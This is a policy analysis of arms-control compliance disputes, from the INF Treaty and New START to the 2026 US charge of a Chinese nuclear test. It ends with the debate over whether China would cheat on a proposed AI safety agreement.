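In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that had no inspectors. The protocol, under negotiation since 1995, would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and submit to an investigation if another member accused them. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would neither improve the ability to verify compliance nor deter a government that wanted germ weapons. He also said it would put American defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.

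The American objection was about how a country could cheat, and did not depend on anyone having broken the protocol. Because work on germ weapons looks so much like vaccine research, a cheat could declare one laboratory, show it to visitors and do the illegal work elsewhere. The history of the Soviet programme made this a serious concern. The draft's supporters thought that a false declaration, and the need to keep up a cover story in front of visitors, would give investigators leads, though they did not claim that visits would find every weapon.

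American officials complained that inspectors would see too little abroad and too much at home, as they had about the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In November 2001 Bolton told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that several governments were pursuing germ weapons, and he was most confident about Iraq. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had abandoned its programme in the mid-1990s. That error does not show that the protocol was sound, but it weakens the claim that American intelligence made outside visits unnecessary.

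Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, far below weapons grade. The deal was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to get enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected it each time.

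President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He pointed to documents that Israel had just published about Iran's past weapons work, most of which dated from before 2004. The documents showed that Iran had lied about its history, which was a good reason to watch it closely, but they did not show that it was breaking the deal. Trump's main argument was that even if Iran fully complied, it could be close to a bomb within a short time, because the main limits on enrichment were due to expire by 2031. He also wanted the deal to cover Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

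Iran kept to the limits for about a year after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal and then began to exceed them openly. It started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that it could make a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to an interview in War on the Rocks, the attacks did not eliminate Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium or its ability to make a weapon from it.

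Iran's large breaches came after the United States had left the agreement and restored its sanctions, when the limits still had years to run. Supporters of the exit can say that Iran would have done much the same once the limits expired, but nobody can test that.

### A missile in two kinds of test

The INF Treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 to 5 in 1988, is the clearest case of a president leaving an agreement after a real violation. It banned only ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so Russia was free to develop a sea-launched cruise missile of that range.

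In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had used the INF Treaty's testing rules to develop a banned missile. Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look innocent, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The Congressional Research Service report *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out this account, along with most of what the US and Russian governments said in public.

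Russia's main defence was that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres when fired to its maximum range in September 2017. That could not settle the matter, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. A missile with fuel for 2,000 kilometres would have broken the treaty even if Russia had only ever flown it for 480. To judge compliance, an observer therefore had to know the missile's fuel load, weight and engine as well as its test record.

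The INF Treaty classified a ballistic missile by the longest distance to which a country had tested it, and some critics thought Russia was exploiting this rule. Russia tested its RS-26 once to about 5,800 kilometres, which made it a legal long-range missile, and then twice to about 2,050. In 1988, when senators asked about this possibility, the lead American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told them that a single test beyond 5,500 kilometres would take a missile out of the treaty. Neither Obama nor Trump officially called the RS-26 a violation.

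### What Washington disclosed, and when

The tests began in 2008, but the public learned the missile's name only nine years later.

| When | What the US government disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Its concerns about the tests | Members of Congress |
| May 2013 | The same concerns | Russia |
| January 2014 | The same concerns | NATO allies |
| July 2014 | A formal finding of violation, without naming the missile | The public |
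| 2017 | That it had given Russia the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved | The public |
| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 | The public |
| November 2018 | How Russia had combined the two kinds of test | The public |

In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet about Russia's cruise missile tests to protect New START, which the Senate had approved in December 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, responded to such complaints in 2015, saying that the United States had known in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile but learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched.

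The dates fit both explanations. Coats's later description of the tests supports Gottemoeller, since analysts would have learned little from the early launches from a fixed stand. Coats served a president who had no reason to protect Obama. Gottemoeller, however, had negotiated New START and so had an interest in the answer. Nobody has shown that officials were certain of a violation before the 2010 vote, but a senator might still have wanted to know that a Russian missile puzzled them.

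Secrecy also made the charge easier to deny. Until late 2017, Russian officials complained that Washington had given no details and said they did not know which missile it meant. They acknowledged the 9M729 after the United States named it, and then disputed only its range. The United States never published its tracking data.

Outsiders had more reason to believe this charge than many earlier ones. In October 2018 Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". The next month the Dutch government announced that it could independently confirm the violation, and on 4 December all the NATO foreign ministers endorsed the finding. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and so is not a neutral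 source, but its account fits what the Americans had said.

### The launchers in Romania

Russia accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty as well. Its most serious complaint concerned an American missile-defence base in Romania that began operating in 2016. The interceptors there sit in a land-based version of the MK-41, a launcher that American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that the United States could put Tomahawks in the Romanian launchers.

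American officials replied that the launcher in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. They also relied on the treaty's wording, which the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat circular". The treaty banned launchers that fired ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Tomahawk counted as a sea-launched missile unless it had been launched from the ground. Nobody had done that, so the American case was good under the treaty's text. But Russian satellites could not check the launcher's software. Earlier treaties had required visible differences between weapons that otherwise looked alike, but the INF Treaty did not require any for this launcher.

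Russia also objected to armed drones, which arguably fit the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return after a mission. In *Statement on the INF Treaty and Recommendations for Managing the Fallout*, Vaddi and Perkovich (2019), who opposed Trump's handling of the dispute, still called Russia's allegation about Romania false and an attempt to shift blame.

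At a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile if the Americans demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official in charge, said an inspection would not confirm how far the missile could fly.

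She was right about the display Russia staged eight days later, where foreign attachés saw a canister. An inspection that measured the fuel tank might have narrowed the dispute, but it would have covered only the missile Russia chose to bring.

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an MK-41 launcher on an island off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the system was not the one it had in Romania. The test showed that Moscow's worry about the launcher had some basis, though not that the Romanian base had broken the treaty.

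### Congress and the October announcement

Republicans in Congress wanted a stronger response than Obama gave, though for years they stopped short of ending the treaty. In 2014 the House voted in a defence bill to call Russia's conduct a "material breach" and ask the president to consider whether to stay in the treaty. Congress dropped this from the final law, which stated that it was in the American interest for the treaty to remain in effect. In 2017 the House tried to release the United States from the ban if the president confirmed the violation. Congress dropped that too, but ordered the Pentagon to start a programme to develop a ground-launched missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed research as long as nobody tested the missile.

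The 2018 defence law went further, stating Congress's opinion that Russia's breach entitled the United States to suspend the treaty, but it left the formal decision to the president.

The Trump administration reviewed its policy in 2017, then announced that it would keep the INF Treaty and press Russia with diplomacy, sanctions and missile research. The State Department's Thomas Shannon called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". On 20 October 2018, after a rally in Elko, Nevada, Trump told reporters that he was leaving the treaty. *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that he called it "unacceptable" for the United States to keep to the agreement while Russia and China were building missiles of the kind it banned.

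The evidence against Russia had changed little in those ten months. The main change was Bolton's appointment as Trump's national security adviser in April. Reif thought the decision had come together quickly and showed Bolton's influence. In 2011, three years before the government publicly accused Russia, Bolton and another former official, Paula DeSutter, had argued in the Wall Street Journal that the United States should either bring more countries into the treaty or abandon it.

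Senator Lindsey Graham supported the withdrawal because "the Russians have been cheating". Bob Corker, a Republican who had helped Obama win approval of New START, said that undoing such treaties would be "a huge mistake". In November four Democratic senators introduced a bill to withhold money for the new missiles until the administration named an ally willing to host them.

### Leaving or pressing from inside

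Two months before Trump's announcement, Gray and Costlow (2018) argued in *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* that the United States should leave. They wrote that Russia had been violating the treaty for ten years and had kept deploying the 9M729, even though the United States had raised the matter repeatedly, spent more than $6 billion on reinforcing Europe, begun research on a missile of its own and obtained a strong NATO statement. They inferred that Putin knew about the violation and had decided that it served Russia, so more talks would not help.

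They added that staying in a treaty that only one side obeyed would teach Russia, and any future partner, that violations have no consequences. They thought a Russian promise to return to compliance would mean little, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and only a new agreement could restore them.

Vaddi and Perkovich, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agreed that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, but they thought that leaving would free Russia from the treaty while the United States took the blame. They wanted Washington to test publicly whether Moscow would comply, and to answer the threat with weapons at sea and in the air, which the treaty allowed. Their colleague James Acton mostly blamed Russia for the treaty's collapse but also faulted Washington for "failing to explore creative options to save the treaty".

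Stephen Rademaker, who had overseen arms control in George W. Bush's State Department, had made a similar point to Congress. Russia had complained about the treaty since at least 2005 and raised the idea of leaving it in 2007. He said it would be a mistake to respond in a way that the Russians would see "as a reward rather than as a punishment".

Both camps could appeal to the 1980s, when Moscow agreed to give up its missiles only after American missiles had arrived in Europe. Gray and Costlow took this as a lesson in standing firm. In 1983, however, the United States had a missile ready to deploy and allies who had agreed to take it. In 2018 it had neither, and leaving the treaty gave it only the right to build one. Gray and Costlow also said that pressure had failed, but the administration had announced its combined strategy only in December 2017, and Reif could not tell which parts of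 it officials had carried out.

The weakest part of the case for staying in the INF Treaty was that its supporters could not say how many more years of violation would justify leaving. Russia had already used the first ten to build and deploy the missile. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". If he was right the first time, the United States could have waited, though its treaties would have lost some credibility.

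### China's part in the decision

China had never joined the INF Treaty, so it was not violating the treaty when it built hundreds of missiles of the kind the treaty banned. Trump mentioned China alongside Russia in his first remarks on leaving, and Bolton told reporters in Moscow three days later that the treaty was "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries".

Supporters of withdrawal argued that truck-mounted missiles in Japan or the Philippines would be useful because American air bases in Asia were vulnerable to attack and ships were already overcommitted. Opponents answered that no government had offered to host the missiles. Gray and Costlow treated China as a side issue and based their argument on Russia.

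Russian officials had made the same complaint first. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a former defence minister, told Defense Secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Later that year the two governments jointly asked other countries to join, and none did. Both governments therefore had a reason to leave that was unrelated to the other's conduct. Russia stayed in the treaty while secretly building the missile, and the United States stayed until it could blame its own withdrawal on Russia.

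The two American motives, Russia's violation and China's missiles, are hard to separate. Obama knew about the violation and stayed in the treaty, which suggests that it was not enough by itself to make a president leave. China's missile arsenal had also been growing for years without causing an exit. Bolton's record suggests that he would have advised leaving even without a violation, and Bush had left the ABM Treaty without one. But the violation made leaving easier to defend than it would have been if China had been the only reason. The German and Japanese governments criticized Trump's announcement in October, but by 1 February 2019 NATO was saying that Russia would "bear sole responsibility for the end of the Treaty".

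The United States gave notice the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. In April 2024 the US Army took a ground-launched missile system that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines for an exercise, and left it there. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the missile was based on the RS-26.

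### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. Members shared the pictures, which mattered most to small countries without satellites. On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations.

Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It had also kept aircraft at least ten kilometres from the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it treated as independent countries. In September 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. Russia offered a legal excuse for each restriction. The United States had already responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and barring Russian crews from staying overnight at some American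 airfields.

The treaty's leading opponents in the Senate were Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ted Cruz of Texas, who had introduced a resolution in October 2019 calling for withdrawal. Cotton had also sponsored a bill in 2017 to fund a new INF-range missile. When Trump announced his decision, Cotton said that the treaty had "died an asset of Russian intelligence". Much of his case had little to do with Russian compliance. He objected that Russian aircraft could legally photograph American bases and infrastructure. Those aircraft would have seen more of the United States if Russia had kept every rule. He also argued that replacing the two ageing American aircraft would waste money when satellites took better pictures.

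Supporters answered that satellites could already show Russia most of what its crews saw, and that the flights were worth more to the allies than to Washington. The previous December, Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to tell it 120 days before notifying other members of a withdrawal. The administration did not wait, and its lawyers held that the requirement interfered with the president's powers. No court ruled on the question.

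The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share pictures from their flights over Russia with Washington. They did not give the assurance it wanted, and Russia left in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

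## The end of New START and new charges of secret nuclear tests, 2020 to 2026

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the two presidents could extend it for up to five years without going back to the Senate.

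In 2020 the Trump administration was reluctant to extend New START unless China joined the talks and Russia accepted limits on its shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. In October Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not agree on how to verify a freeze. President Biden then extended the treaty for the full five years, two days before it would have lapsed. Charges of cheating played little part in this dispute, and the State Department was still certifying each year that Russia was complying with the treaty.

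### An open refusal

Both countries stopped on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was closing its bases to inspectors. It argued that Western sanctions kept Russian inspectors from getting visas and flying to the United States, but American officials denied this. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission that was due to discuss the problem.

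On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and failing to hold a required meeting. Unlike most of the charges against Moscow since the 1970s, this one needed no secret evidence, because Russia had refused openly. It was harder to establish how many warheads Russia had deployed. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside missiles, which inspectors had counted by looking under the nose cones of selected missiles. Without those inspections, the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2022, though it did not formally accuse Russia of exceeding the limit.

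President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said that the United States wanted to defeat Russia strategically and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and that it was therefore absurd for Americans to expect to inspect them. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits until 2026. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, over the next few months, stopped giving Russia most of the data the treaty required.

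Since 2018 Russia had accused the United States of meeting the limits partly by excluding launchers and bombers that should have counted. The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, which removed 56 launchers from the count, and the Air Force had converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia said it could not confirm that these conversions were irreversible. The United States also left out four silos that it classed as training silos. If all 101 launchers and bombers had counted, the American total would have been 901 instead of 800.

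American officials answered that they had followed the treaty's procedures. Russia's complaint resembled the one they had made in 1975 about the Soviet launch-control silos. As with the launchers in Romania, Russia was objecting to what the United States could do with its equipment. This was a reasonable worry, but it did not show that the United States had broken the treaty.

### Why the limits lapsed

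In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a new one, according to Le Poidevin in *US calls for new multilateral arms control agreement following New START expiry*. In his post he described the old treaty as badly negotiated and grossly violated.

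Most of the arguments against Putin's offer were about China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing" arsenal (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). Some American politicians also argued that keeping the limits would have hindered a response to China's build-up (Gulf Today 2026). Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in 2023 to leave New START and require any successor to include China and cover all Russian nuclear weapons.

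Thomas DiNanno (2026) gave the fullest statement of the administration's reasons on 6 February in Geneva, in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, an address to the Conference on Disarmament, the main international forum for arms talks. He called China's unconstrained build-up "the crux of the problem" and said China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He objected that New START left out thousands of Russian short-range weapons and newer systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He also cited "serial Russian violations", but his objections about China and the uncovered weapons did not depend on them.

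He also wanted the United States to be free to build more nuclear weapons. With the limits gone, he said, it could expand its current forces and field new shorter-range nuclear weapons if the president chose to. He called the expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", which was misleading, since New START had limited Russia's long-range forces too. A better version of his argument is that a limit suited to one rival may be too low for a country that has to deter two. Better verification of Russia would not have settled whether 1,550 warheads were too few for that, because that is a question about American strategy.

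The cheating charge was more relevant to Putin's offer than to the treaty itself, which could not legally be extended again. Nobody had inspected a Russian missile base for nearly six years, and the offer did not restore inspections. A senator who distrusted Russia could reasonably have asked how anyone would know whether it was keeping to a voluntary limit on warheads. Supporters could reply that American intelligence would have to count Russian warheads without inspectors whether or not there was a limit.

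### From "probably" to a date

In the same speech, DiNanno accused China of secret nuclear testing, a charge that American officials had previously made mainly against Russia. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia "probably" was not keeping to its testing moratorium under the American zero-yield standard. Two weeks later the agency dropped the "probably" and stated that Russia had carried out tests that produced a nuclear yield, but it published no evidence.

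A group of senior advisers to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the monitoring network, responded that all the treaty's signatories shared the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO (2019)). Their statement addressed the old complaint that the treaty does not define an explosion, but it could not show whether Russia was complying. Later US compliance reports described the alleged Russian tests as "supercritical", meaning they started a self-sustaining chain reaction.

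The reports were more cautious about China. The 2020 edition listed heavy activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, the use of chambers that can contain explosions, and interruptions in data from Chinese monitoring stations. It concluded that these raised "concerns", the mildest grade of finding, about China's adherence to zero yield. The CTBTO said the data had been flowing normally since the previous August. According to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, DiNanno's speech was the first time Washington had publicly accused China of a specific test.

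Trump had already acted on the general suspicion of secret testing. On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, he announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would conduct any such test, said the planned work did not involve nuclear explosions. DiNanno told the Geneva meeting that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a yield. The Washington Times (2026) took this to mean that Trump was prepared to resume explosive testing.

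### 22 June 2020

DiNanno charged that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had carried out one test on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese military had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a large cavity. China had signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date (Floyd, 2026). This was more precise than his October 2025 claim, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025).

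On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement as a refutation of the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the statement left open the possibility of a test with a yield of less than 500 tonnes.

Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said that it looked like a single blast and was "not typical of mining explosions" (Star Tribune). Mining companies usually fire a series of charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a different pattern.

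Floyd then confirmed on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the morning of the alleged blast. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said their cause could not be determined with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart, although location estimates for such weak signals can be badly off. Yeaw described a single blast, which would account for at most one of the two events.

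The seismic formula for eastern Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of what magnitude 2.75 could mean:

log₁₀ *Y* = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

This makes the yield *Y* about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons. If the cavity muffled the explosion by the full factor of 70 that Jon Kyl cited in 1999, the real yield would be about 380 tons, in the range that DiNanno described. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change either figure by a factor of about 2.5, and the formula may not hold for such small explosions or for the rock at Lop Nur.

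The same signal therefore fits a modest chemical blast and a nuclear test of several hundred tons. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences panel thought a country might be able to hide a fully muffled test of that size. Such a test would also have been large enough to be useful, since Daryl Kimball's argument that small tests teach little applied to yields below a few hundred tons. A former senior official told CNN that the test was connected to China's effort to modernize its arsenal, KEYT reported. These points make the charge plausible but are not evidence that the event was nuclear.

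### What outsiders could check

According to Liang, an independent foundation examined the charge and could not "confirm or refute" it. By 17 February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it either (*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM). By contrast, NATO governments had eventually endorsed the American finding on Russia's INF missile.

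Even perfect seismic records could not have shown that so small an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas could have, but a small test deep underground may release none. Xenon-133, one of the gases that monitors look for, also has a half-life of about five days, and DiNanno made his charge more than five and a half years after the event. Longer-lived residue would still be in the rock, but inspectors would have to reach the right tunnel and take samples to find it.

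The test ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 specific countries. Nine of them, including the United States and China, had still not ratified it. The Senate's refusal to consent in 1999 therefore helped prevent inspections that the United States could have sought in China.

American officials may have had better evidence, such as intercepted messages or a source inside the Chinese programme. DiNanno's claim about why the Chinese military hid the tests suggests that he had more than a seismic record. But he did not disclose any such evidence, and a government that keeps its sources secret cannot expect others to accept them as proof. He was also certain that there had been a nuclear test, while Yeaw spoke only of a "probable explosion". China could not disprove the charge by denying it, and according to Yeaw it had refused to allow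 seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. An innocent government might refuse out of general secrecy, but the refusal left China with no good way to clear itself.

### A moratorium without a referee

Without a treaty in force, the main restraint on testing is a set of national moratoria, which Richard Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, described as informal and unilateral but reciprocal. Each government refrains from testing on the understanding that the others will too, and each judges for itself whether they have. A charge that nobody can check is therefore enough to give a government a reason to resume testing. Under a treaty, that government would at least have to give formal notice of withdrawal.

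China accused the United States of "fabricating a pretext" for resuming nuclear tests, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA. The technical case for resuming them was weak. Senator Jack Reed told a hearing in May 2026 that the heads of the weapons laboratories had certified for 25 years in a row that the United States did not need to test (CNDP). The main remaining argument was parity with Russia and China, which depended almost entirely on the charges of secret testing. Trump's critics could not show that the charges were a pretext, because secrecy prevented them from showing that the charges were false.

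Testing "on an equal basis" would also be hard to observe. If the United States matched the tiny tests it attributes to Russia, foreign stations would probably miss them, and Moscow could make the same unprovable charge against Washington. In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty, which put it in the same position as the United States, and said it would not test unless Washington did. Three years later Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy to international organizations in Vienna, said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*). Floyd warned the Russian newspaper Kommersant that a test by any major nuclear power could set off a "domino effect".

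### Towards site visits

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the charge against China. The experiment could improve models of how a cavity muffles a blast, but it could not show how the rock at Lop Nur carries the signal. The same kind of uncertainty had led American analysts to overestimate Soviet tests.

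Visits to test sites would help more. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, suggested that countries let each other's observers monitor subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that Washington was open to including test sites. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first (Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). A visit to a laboratory would not resolve the 2020 charge, and a visit to Lop Nur might not either if China chose which tunnels to show.

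American and Chinese officials also met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, to discuss the testing charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards arms limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, though an American official had said after Trump and Xi met in September that Xi left no opening for three-way talks.

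One proposed first limit was a voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* noted that China would probably not reach that number even if it loaded every launcher it had. That might make the promise easy for Beijing to accept, but the limit would do little to slow the Chinese build-up that Rubio and DiNanno gave as their main reason for letting New START lapse.

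## The charge that China would cheat on an AI agreement, 2025 to 2026

By late November 2026 the United States and China had made no binding agreement on AI, and the Senate had no AI treaty before it, but opponents of such an agreement were already arguing that China would break it.

### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on AI safety, but little came of this over the summer. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue".

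Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the channel was still not working, and officials were contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had discussed the idea with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, said the two sides would use that month's meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

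Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoting Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

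There is little in this for either side to violate, because nobody has said publicly what counts as a major military action or how much a human has to do to be "involved". In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. Each government could cite the other's plans as evidence of bad faith, and there is no text to check the charge against.

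Trump's own position was unclear. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the same gathering he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

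### Proposals that would need checking

In September Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington state and 16 other Democrats went much further, asking Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. One government could check a common testing rule by asking to see the other's results, but to check a pause it would need confidence that nobody in the other country was secretly training a more powerful model.

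Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that humans cannot control and pause the most advanced development until a new federal agency set safety rules. Casar wanted to pair this with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. Sanders compared the treaty to the arms agreement that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*).

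The comparison makes the proposal look easier to verify than it is. The INF Treaty banned missiles that inspectors could recognize and measure. Even the company that built an AI system may not know whether humans can control it, so two governments could argue over what counts as a controllable system, as governments have over what counts as a nuclear "explosion".

The American pause would also come before any treaty, and Casar argued that it would show China that the United States was serious. Someone could oppose that pause without believing that China would cheat, because China would not yet have promised anything.

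Some sceptics supported measures that do not depend on China. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, opposed a pause but wanted developers to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who also thought slowing down was not an option, had introduced a bill with a Republican colleague to require this.

### "Intends to cheat"

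Dodge and Hochberg (2026) made the most complete version of the cheating charge in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing that China wanted arms control for AI partly "because Beijing intends to cheat". The National Institute for Public Policy, which had published the 2018 case for leaving the INF Treaty, released the article in July. Michaela Dodge is a researcher there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

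They reasoned that a treaty would bind only the American side, because American courts would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compared this to Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty, which limited German forces after the First World War, and to Soviet conduct during the Cold War.

The point about courts is serious, because an American employee who knew of a secret violation could go to Congress, the press or a lawyer, while a Chinese employee would take a much greater risk in speaking up. But this shows only that China would find it easier to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg cite no document, official or intelligence finding to show that Beijing has decided to do so.

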